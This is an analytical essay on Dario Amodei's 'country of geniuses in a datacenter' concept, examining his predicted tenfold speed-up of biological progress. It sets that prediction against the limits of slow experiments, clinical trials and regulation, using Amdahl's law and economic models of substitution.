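# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the returns to intelligence it assumes

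## What the 2024 essay says

"A country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's phrase for an artificial intelligence more capable than the best human experts, running as millions of copies at once. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He used the phrase in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to sum up his definition of "powerful AI". In the essay, he lists things that would hold such a system back, such as slow experiments and missing data, but predicts that biology and medicine would still make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of its arrival.

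Amodei did laboratory research in biology before he worked on AI. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a post on a legal-technology blog, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and became vice president of research at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and others. In the essay he recalls collecting protein data by mass spectrometry, which was noisy and missed a lot, and building probes to record from small groups of neurons.

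Amodei also has a large financial stake in AI. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, values each of the seven co-founders' holdings at about $20 billion. All seven have pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. Amodei anticipated suspicion about his motives in the 2024 essay. One reason he gives there for Anthropic's relative silence about the benefits of AI is that companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's expression for praising what one already owns.

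He wrote the essay because people who heard him talk about risk took him for a pessimist. It describes a world in which everything goes right in five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He calls the predictions guesses, says they could easily be wrong, and hopes that a group of specialists will write a better version. He claims professional experience only in biology and neuroscience. For the essay's purposes, he assumes that powerful AI will arrive and considers the five to ten years afterwards, so every prediction is counted from the day the system exists, not from 2024.

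### Powerful AI

Amodei avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. By "intelligence" he means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, that works across many fields. Powerful AI, in his definition, has six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
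2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use.
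5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

In the phrase, "geniuses" refers to the quality of the thinking. "Country" refers to the number of copies and their ability to divide up work and cooperate. It also hints at autonomy, since the inhabitants of a country act without waiting to be asked. "In a datacenter" means that these minds have no bodies and act on the world remotely, through screens, instruments and people who do physical work for them.

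The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" doesn't mention speed, but Amodei's definition has the AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that figure on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to run slower and better chips run faster, and he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far. A copy working at ten times human speed does ten years of thinking in a calendar year. This is different from having ten times as many people, who could not finish a long argument any sooner if every step depended on the one before. Amodei also cautions in the definition that the system may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

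### Two extremes

Amodei rejects two answers to the question of how fast such a country would solve hard problems. One is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, an event often called the Singularity. He replies that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that even geniuses would need time to build hardware and run biological experiments.

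The other answer is that real-world data or social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this as a worry, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He finds it as implausible as the Singularity, because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, particularly if they could act as well as analyse. He expects the truth to be a messy mixture of the two that varies from task to task.

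### Marginal returns to intelligence

To sort out the mixture, he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten planes and six pilots, a seventh pilot puts another plane in the air. But if it already has ten pilots, planes are the limiting factor, and an eleventh pilot adds nothing until the air force buys another plane. Economists call planes and pilots complements because having more of one raises the value of the other.

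Amodei proposes to treat intelligence as one such input. For any task, he would ask how much being smarter helps and over what period, then look for what becomes the limiting factor once intelligence is plentiful. He knows of little economic work on this question. The closest he can name is on "general purpose technologies", economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy, and on the less visible investments firms must make before those inventions pay off. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Cowen co-writes, excerpts the passage about planes and pilots.

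### The five limiting factors

Amodei's list of what limits intelligence, or complements it, has five entries, and he offers it as a guess.

The first limit the essay gives on what intelligence can achieve is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so it may be impossible to shorten experiments on them beyond a certain point. A cell culture takes days or weeks, an animal study takes months, and a study of people takes years or sometimes decades. Hardware, materials science, communication with people and existing software also impose delays. An AI that has to learn from the world faces the same delays. Scientists also often need many experiments in sequence, each building on the last. Amodei concludes that a major project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

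Amodei also argues that a lack of data can limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists are very ingenious and have produced many theories, but accelerators yield too little data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Another limit is the intrinsic complexity of the system being studied. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors in what is known about them grow exponentially. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that pull on one another by gravity. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely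 extends it to twenty days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. If the starting error is δ, the largest tolerable error is Δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast holds for a time T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), which grows only with the logarithm of the precision. An enormous increase in computing power therefore extends the forecast only slightly, and in practice measurement errors may reduce even that gain.

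Amodei's category of constraints from humans covers anything that can't be done without breaking laws, hurting people or damaging society. He says an AI with good values would not want to do such things, and he leaves AIs without good values to the discussion of risk. Many human arrangements, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments, are inefficient but hard to change. He cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work well but have done much less good than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

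The fifth entry is physical law, which he calls a starker version of the first. Nothing travels faster than light, and stirred pudding cannot be unstirred. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits the density of computation.

### Steps, waits and numbers

Several of these limits involve time, which can limit work in different ways. Suppose a bakery takes four hours to make a loaf, most of which the dough spends rising. The dough must rise before it can be baked, so a second baker would not finish the loaf any sooner. This need to do the steps in order is called serial dependence. The rise is also an unavoidable delay, because the yeast works at the same pace whoever is in the kitchen. With enough staff, bowls and ovens, though, the bakery can make a hundred loaves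 at once in the same four hours. This increases its throughput, the number of loaves finished per day, a hundredfold without shortening the time each loaf takes.

Amodei uses the computing term "latency" for the time an experiment takes, and says researchers must repeat experiments some irreducible number of times to learn what they cannot deduce by logic. He adds that better design may reduce the number of rounds, and that a very large number of projects can run at the same time. Developing a new bread recipe has similar limits. If each loaf takes four hours and the baker has to taste it before deciding what to change, five attempts take twenty hours. A more gifted baker might learn more from each loaf and need only three attempts, or twelve hours, but even one who succeeds on the first try needs four hours.

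### Limits that give way

Amodei adds that limits that are strict in the short run may yield to intelligence in the long run. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals, and physicists might build the bigger accelerator. Reformers might improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and better science might make human trials cheaper and less necessary. In his picture, the other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but intelligence increasingly "routes around" them, though they never quite disappear. He treats physical laws as absolute.

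He applies the same reasoning to AI itself. In a footnote, he writes that powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually determine the pace of science. He says the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order.

### Later versions of the phrase

Amodei has reused the phrase several times, with larger numbers and for other purposes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) repeated the six-part definition and then posed a problem for a national security adviser, in which a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027. All of them are much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. In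 the 2024 essay he had written only of "millions" of copies. The number rose to 100 million in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 set of proposals to governments that includes changes to drug approval. There he imagined a nation assigning its geniuses in blocks of 10 million to tasks such as military strategy, drone manufacture and intelligence work, with one block left for general scientific advancement. Both figures come from thought experiments.

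Amodei's expected date for powerful AI has also moved. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it might be one to two years away, and saw a very strong chance that it would come within the next few. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him the following month in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the odds at 90% within ten years and described one to two years, perhaps one to three, as a fifty-fifty hunch. He said of the country of geniuses, "We don't have that now." Patel reminded him that Anthropic had predicted systems of roughly this kind for late 2026 or early 2027. In June Amodei tied the date to the scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers give them more computing power. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the pattern held for "a year or two longer", which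 points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September, in an interview summarised in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the pace of AI progress a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down."

In all these versions he has distinguished the arrival of the system from its effects. He noted in January that many of the consequences for society may come a few years after the technology. He described arrival to Patel as the "starting gun", after which somebody still has to make the biological discoveries, manufacture the drugs, get them through the regulators and deliver them to patients. He recalled that getting the COVID vaccine to everyone took a year and a half, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote parts of Africa, even though a vaccine has existed for half a century. He thought polio was the hardest case and did not expect most of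 AI's benefits to spread that slowly.

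## How the essay gets from its limits to a tenfold speed-up

Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Yet he also says that slow experiments, intrinsic complexity and a lack of good data all hold biology back. Biologists have plenty of measurements, he says, but few that separate the effect they care about from the 10,000 other things going on. Legal and bureaucratic constraints apply later, during clinical trials.

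Many biologists doubt that AI can do much about this. They object, Amodei reports, that AI may analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve what it receives. He replies that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, from choosing the experiments to inventing new methods of measurement.

### The argument step by step

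Amodei does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes down to six claims:

1. A small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. Examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.
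2. With many more talented, creative researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often, or more.
3. Powerful AI would do the work of those researchers.
4. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different groups can work on them at the same time.
5. Most of the rest of biology and medicine follows from them.
6. Experiments and clinical trials cause delays, but these are short enough to leave time for several attempts within five to ten years.

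At ten times the usual rate, five years would bring 50 years of progress, and ten years would bring 100. If the normal pace is one major discovery a year, that means 50 to 100 major discoveries. Amodei suggests imagining what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would do for medicine.

Amodei bases the tenfold figure mainly on the history of major discoveries, many of which he thinks people could have made years earlier. Even if he is right, faster discoveries alone would not make progress as a whole ten times faster. Suppose major discoveries account for a share s of progress, AI makes that share ten times faster, and the rest continues as before. The overall speed-up is then 10s + (1 − s). If s is one half, the speed-up is 5.5, and five to ten years bring about 27 to 55 years of progress. If s is 0.9, the speed-up is 9.1. It reaches ten only if everything else speeds up too, so the tenfold figure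 depends heavily on the claim that the rest of medicine follows.

Amodei's examples show that new treatments depend on new tools. Nobody could develop a gene-editing therapy before researchers could edit genes. But somebody still has to design each therapy, test it in people and manufacture it, and having ten times as many tools doesn't make that work ten times faster.

Critics disagree about how far intelligence alone would speed up the discoveries themselves. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a critique from early 2025, describes Amodei's theory as plausible. McCarty is more doubtful in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply from the science publisher Asimov Press, arguing that tools such as CRISPR ultimately come from understanding how cells work, and that biologists need faster experiments and better data to gain that understanding. For example, they still need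 a laboratory test to find out whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

Amodei thinks scientists could make hundreds more discoveries if they were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know. If so, much of the early work is thinking, which powerful AI would do quickly, but more of it has to wait for cells to grow if McCarty is right.

### Why 1,000 years could be easier than 100

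To explain why the speed-up should be tenfold and not a hundredfold, Amodei says he is very sceptical that powerful AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. But he is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, that it could deliver 1,000 years in five to ten. This looks odd at first, because 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one.

A constant cap on throughput can't explain his view. Suppose laboratories could deliver at most c years' worth of progress per calendar year. Getting 100 years of progress in one year would require c to be at least 100. Getting 1,000 years in ten would require the same, and getting 1,000 in five would require at least 200. A cap low enough to rule out the first would also rule out the other two.

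A fixed delay would explain this pattern. Suppose the first experiments produce nothing for two years, and parallel projects then deliver 125 years' worth of progress per year. The total is zero after one year and 8 × 125, or 1,000, after ten. More generally, the total is c × (W − L), where c is the yearly rate, L is the initial delay and W is a window longer than L. Amodei describes his view in similar terms, as an "unavoidable constant delay" with perhaps "massive parallelism" on top. Growth in the number of laboratories during the decade would produce the same pattern, since most of the output would come late, but the laboratories would also take time to build.

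How long the delay lasts depends on how many steps must be done one after another. If a project has d such steps and each takes at least time t, the project takes at least d × t, unless researchers find a way to remove a step or make one faster.

Dividing the window by t gives the number of rounds that fit. McCarty puts the time to copy a piece of DNA and insert it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, at up to a week. The table's figure of six months for an animal study is an assumption. The one-year figure for a drug comes from the 2024 essay. The figure of seven to eight years comes from Amodei's June 2026 policy proposals, where he gives it as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline.

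| One round of | Time per round | Complete rounds in 5 years | Complete rounds in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying DNA and inserting it into cells | 1 week | 260 | 520 |
| An animal study | 6 months | 10 | 20 |
| Testing a drug, as Amodei assumed in 2024 | 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| Taking a drug through the regulatory pipeline at the pace typical in 2026 | 7 to 8 years | 0 | 1 |

For laboratory tools, the argument holds up fairly well. A team that needs fifty rounds of cell experiments to perfect a technique could finish in about a year, and there is some room to go faster. McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for *E. coli*. Much of the remaining delay comes from a lack of money. Making a single human gene from scratch costs several hundred dollars, so testing a million of them would cost hundreds of millions. That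 limits how many ideas researchers can test, but a country of geniuses could cover the cost if it were rich enough.

Medicines are harder to fit in. Amodei assumes that a drug would take about a year from start to finish and need "a few tries". Three tries would then take three years, which leaves time to spare. At the seven to eight years typical today, they would take 21 to 24 years. His one-year figure is for a drug that works extremely well. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and he points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. The prediction therefore depends on whether AI can find drugs good enough to make one-year trials normal.

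The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei. A drug that fails badly often fails early, so researchers may learn what went wrong long before eight years have passed. They can also test some candidates in parallel instead of one after another. If twenty unrelated candidates each have a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But this only helps if the candidates fail for different reasons. Twenty Alzheimer's drugs based on the same mistaken theory would probably all fail, and researchers would need a second round to try a different theory. Amodei writes that scientists have had a very hard time working out what causes Alzheimer's.

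The same calculation applies to discoveries that build on one another. If each discovery takes three one-year rounds of testing in people, only three can follow in succession within ten years. If each is a laboratory tool that takes ten one-month rounds, twelve can. A century of human research could easily contain longer sequences, and a thousand years almost certainly would. Amodei's claim that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent may be enough for the compressed century, but the 1,000-year version requires far more independence.

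In 2026 Amodei also began to warn about a limit on throughput. He told Patel in February that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that "the pipeline will get jammed up", and in June he wrote that without reform, AI would "jam or overload" the regulatory system. Suppose that agencies could handle 100 drugs a year and AI delivered 1,000 in the first year. The last of those would wait about ten years, however short each review was. Under such a limit, output grows only in proportion to the time allowed, so fitting 1,000 years of tested treatments into ten years is no easier than fitting 100 into one. Amodei's 2024 reasoning about parallel work therefore applies to drug approval only if governments expand or simplify the process.

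### Discovered, shown to work, in use

Progress in medicine can mean discovering something, such as a promising drug, showing with evidence from people that it works, or getting it to patients. The difference matters a great deal over just ten years. Suppose AI produces ten major discoveries a year from the first day, and each leads to one treatment. After ten years there are 100 discoveries. If testing takes one year, 90 of the treatments have finished it, but if testing takes seven to eight years, only 20 to 30 have. After five years there are 50 discoveries, and the number of tested treatments is 40 with one-year testing and zero with the longer testing.

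Amodei defines the compressed century as all the progress that biology and medicine would have made in the 21st century. That should include treatments in use, since a century of ordinary medicine would put a great many into use. His specific predictions, which he says don't rest on any rigorous method, vary in what they require:

| Area | What Amodei expects | Stage it has to reach |
|---|---|---|
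| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Shown to work; in use before any disease disappears |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by perhaps 95% or more | In use |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening that can prevent most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR that may cure most existing patients | Shown to work |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means, though existing damage may be hard to reverse | Shown to work |
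| Diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease and other ailments | Better treatment of most of them | Shown to work |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | Shown to work |
| "Biological freedom" | People's full control over weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes | In use |
| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Discovered, but probably not shown to work within ten years |
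| Poor countries | Perhaps half of AI's health benefits reaching even the poorest within five to ten years | In use |

He allows for exceptions. Bacteria that evolve quickly in hospitals may remain a problem, some rare cancers may persist, and genetic diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to be eliminated. Conditions linked to brain structure, such as psychopathy, could also be hard to treat. He leaves out mind uploading, which means copying a brain into software, because he thinks it would probably take more than ten years even with powerful AI.

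The predicted 95% reduction in cancer death rates is more ambitious than the compressed century. Amodei notes that these rates have been falling by about 2% a year for the last few decades. Another 50 to 100 years at that pace would reduce them by 64% to 87%, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. To fall that far in ten years, death rates would have to drop by around 26% every year, starting before most of the new drugs could have finished their trials. Amodei may expect AI to beat the trend, particularly with drugs that attack cancers at a very early stage, but in that case the trend is weak evidence for a 95% reduction.

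Amodei also bases his lifespan prediction on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the 20th century, so he reasons that a compressed century could double it again to 150. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem. Still, he is encouraged by drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and by turtles that live for 200 years. He defends the extrapolation in a footnote by arguing that smooth trends in complicated things always come from adding up very different components.

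Amodei also admits, in footnote 18, that people might achieve the doubling of lifespan within five to ten years and not know it. The oldest person on record died at 122. If a 110-year-old took a perfect treatment on the day it appeared, they would be only 120 ten years later, and nobody could yet say whether the treatment would carry anyone to 150. Doctors could look for earlier signs, such as a sharp fall in death rates among people in their eighties. Amodei hopes for biological markers of ageing that stay reliable even when researchers design treatments to improve them, since a drug might improve a test result without making anyone live longer. But confirming that such a marker predicts long life could itself take decades. Within five to ten years, then, researchers could confirm at most that a treatment for ageing is promising.

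Alzheimer's research has a milder version of the same problem. As McCarty points out, the disease develops over several decades, which makes it hard to follow in any one person. Researchers might find the cause quickly and still have to wait years to see whether healthy people who took a preventive drug stayed healthy.

Amodei has sometimes treated the stages separately, as when he discussed manufacturing, regulation and delivery with Patel, but his public forecasts often combine them. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that in a video for investors that November, before Anthropic's share sale, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease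 and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. For that to happen, nearly everyone who needs a treatment would have to receive it within that time.

The starting point had also changed. In 2024 Amodei counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but the decade in the video began in November 2026, when by his own account powerful AI had not yet arrived. If it arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as his June remarks imply, that would leave roughly eight to nine and a half years to discover, test and deliver the treatments.

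Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. The experts TechSpot describes accept that AI could play an important role but say that long trials rule out complete cures within ten years. This is a strong objection to the promise about relics, but a much weaker one to the narrower claim that AI could discover most of the treatments by then.

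### Applying the limits to wealth and power

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine. He argues that inventing technology has obviously high returns to intelligence, whereas an economy involves many constraints from humans and a lot of intrinsic complexity. He is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty a central planner has in gathering enough information to run an economy without markets. Corruption and weak institutions are further obstacles. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's output of about $2,000 a person would reach about $12,400 in ten years, ignoring population growth. He stresses that such growth won't happen by default.

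Amodei later dropped some of this caution. In January 2026 he wrote that his earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. He didn't mention that the 20% had been a dream scenario, or that it had applied to poor countries. He gave Patel the same range the following month, though he ruled out growth of 300%. By June he thought it "stands to reason" that AI could bring extremely rapid growth.

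Even so, the difference between medicine and economics is defensible. A few researchers can invent a gene-editing tool without persuading millions of people to change what they do, while a poor country can hardly grow at 20% a year unless its officials, firms and workers all change a great deal. Human constraints therefore affect economic growth from the beginning and medicine mostly towards the end. The growth figures also imply a smaller speed-up than the tenfold one he expects in biology. The world economy normally grows by around 3% a year, so 10–20% would be roughly three to seven times faster.

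But this defence covers medical discovery better than medical care. Patients get new treatments through regulators, hospitals and insurers, which are as hard to change as any other part of the economy. Arena Magazine cites the structure of American healthcare as a problem that more intelligence may not solve, because people have had creative ideas for improving it for decades but have lacked the political will to carry them out. Amodei's answer in 2024 was that new medicines, unlike nuclear power, generally reach people once companies have developed them. He similarly argued to Patel that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop something that is clearly the best option and makes a lot of money, but he was more worried about poor countries, where markets work less well.

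Amodei seems to give these limits less weight when he writes about power. In January he judged that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and in June he wrote of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world". He suggested that a nation three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Yet armies need factories, materials and field tests, all of which take time. Arena Magazine makes this objection to his 2024 hope that AI would give democracies military superiority, noting that someone would have to build the new weapons and that the Pentagon might first have to overhaul how it buys them.

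The most charitable explanation is that power is relative. Amodei writes in a footnote to the January essay that seizing power is a matter of amassing enough strength to overcome everyone else. A slow rival is easier to defeat, but a slow rival laboratory doesn't make cancer easier to cure. Suppose a new kind of drone fleet takes two years to build, and one country starts six months before another. The leader has its fleet after two years and the rival after two and a half, so the build time delays the leader's six months without an equal but doesn't shorten them.

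Some of the other limits are weaker here as well. The 2024 list of human constraints assumed an AI that would not want to break laws or hurt people, but somebody trying to seize power might use one that did. Hacking and propaganda are also done largely on computers, so there is no need to wait for cells to grow or to follow patients for years. The explanation is less convincing for physical weapons, because other countries can see what is coming during the two years the leader spends building its drones. They could steal the designs, form alliances or threaten to use the nuclear weapons they already have.

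## What formal models say about speeding up only part of the work

A medical forecast, unlike a contest for power, depends on how long the whole job takes, including the parts AI can't speed up. Amodei doesn't calculate this in the essay. Computer engineers have had a formula for it since the 1960s, and economists have built more elaborate models on the same idea, including two explicitly designed with his country of geniuses in mind.

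### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl was interested in programs that run on many processors at once but contain some steps that must run one after another. Let p be the share of the elapsed time that a better machine can shorten, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, is then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one. Suppose a project takes ten months, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, that half shrinks from five months to a day and a half, but the cells still take five months to grow, so the speed-up is 1.98. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't raise it above 2. In general, the maximum is 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent on the work that AI accelerates.

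| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

At the top of Amodei's range, 100 times human speed, a tenfold gain requires p to be about 0.91, so waiting can make up no more than 9% of the original time. At the bottom, 10 times, it requires p to be 1, so there can be no waiting. Beyond 100 times human speed, faster thinking adds little. With 10% of the time fixed, going from 100 times human speed to infinity raises the overall gain only from 9.2 to 10, whereas halving the fixed share to 5% raises it to 16.8.

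The share p is a share of elapsed time, which can differ a lot from the share of effort. A biologist may spend an hour preparing a culture that then grows for a week. An AI that took over the preparation would do nearly all of the work but deliver the result at most an hour sooner.

Amdahl's law also gives a much lower figure than the earlier calculation about major discoveries. In that calculation, speeding up half of all progress tenfold made the whole 5.5 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up half of a project's elapsed time tenfold makes the project only 1.8 times faster. The earlier figure is higher because it adds up separate kinds of progress, and a slow field doesn't hold back a fast one, whereas a project that needs both thinking and waiting takes as long as the two combined.

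John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines can take on more work instead of finishing the old job sooner. If a laboratory spends half of each day waiting and half working at 100 times its former speed, it gets through 0.5 + 0.5 × 100, or 50.5, days' worth of work. Amodei relies on a similar gain in throughput when he says that many discoveries are independent. But the gain depends on the extra work not creating extra waiting, and testing 100 times as many ideas about cells would ordinarily require many more incubators.

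### The elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but a cleverer scientist might need fewer experiments or learn more from each. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers choose when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because people need one of each whatever the prices, and very high for two brands of sugar, which are nearly interchangeable.

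Let I be the amount of intelligence a laboratory uses in a year and E the number of experiments it runs, both set at 1 to begin with. If the two matter equally, the standard formula for output Y is:

Y = [½ I^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents inside the bracket are −1, and the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(½/I + ½/E). With experiments held at 1, a hundredfold rise in intelligence gives an output of 1.98, and unlimited intelligence gives 2. Amdahl's law gives the same numbers when half the time is fixed, because the two formulas are then the same. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of I × E. A hundredfold rise in intelligence then gives ten times the output, and there is no ceiling.

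| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With unlimited intelligence, it is almost six times higher at an elasticity of 0.8 than at 0.6, and the same noisy data could support either value. The gap is smaller for a hundredfold rise in intelligence, which is closer to what Amodei describes. With equal weights, though, that rise produces his tenfold speed-up only if the elasticity is at least 1.

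The evidence for research suggests a lower elasticity. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports an estimate that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found an elasticity below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated this from differences between the people doing the research, and the elasticity between an AI and a lab incubator may be different.

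Jones also offers an informal argument. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He makes a similar point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made one part of drug design vastly faster without speeding up the whole process much. These examples are good evidence against expecting much from a brilliant tool for a single task, but weaker evidence about a virtual biologist that takes over most of the tasks together.

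### When the money can move

Jones opens his paper with Amodei's passage on marginal returns to intelligence, and his model is the closest anyone has come to answering the question it raises. He divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In the model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others (the elasticity of substitution).

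His ceilings are higher than Amdahl's because a laboratory can move its budget. Suppose it spends half its money on analysis and half on experiments, with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI makes the analysis free and the number of experiments stays the same, output doubles. If the laboratory spends the savings on twice as many experiments, output quadruples. With the same elasticity, when work that takes up a share x of the budget becomes free, the ceiling is 1/(1 − x)² instead of Amdahl's 1/(1 − x).

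About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the non-labour spending goes on things like particle accelerators, buildings and materials, and if AI could replace only half of that spending, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

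Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress cannot become ten times faster until AI does roughly half of the research tasks that people currently do, however productive the AI is. Above that share, the productivity needed for a tenfold speedup falls quickly. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI does 60% of those tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it does 80%. If infinitely productive machines did 90% of the tasks, progress could be up to 225 times faster.

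This is fairly encouraging for Amodei, since taking over more than half of what biologists do seems well within his definition of powerful AI. But a bigger budget buys more incubators without making the cells inside them divide any faster. Jones also takes prices as given, arguing that research is only about 3% of the economy. That works for one laboratory, but if every laboratory in the world tried to double its experiments in the same year, the price of laboratory mice and the wages of people who can handle them would presumably soar.

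He also notes that bottlenecks are often nested. Longer life requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia, diabetes and much else, since the failure of any one organ can be fatal. A tenfold acceleration in some of these fields would extend lifespan less than the average acceleration across fields suggests, because people would still die of the other diseases.

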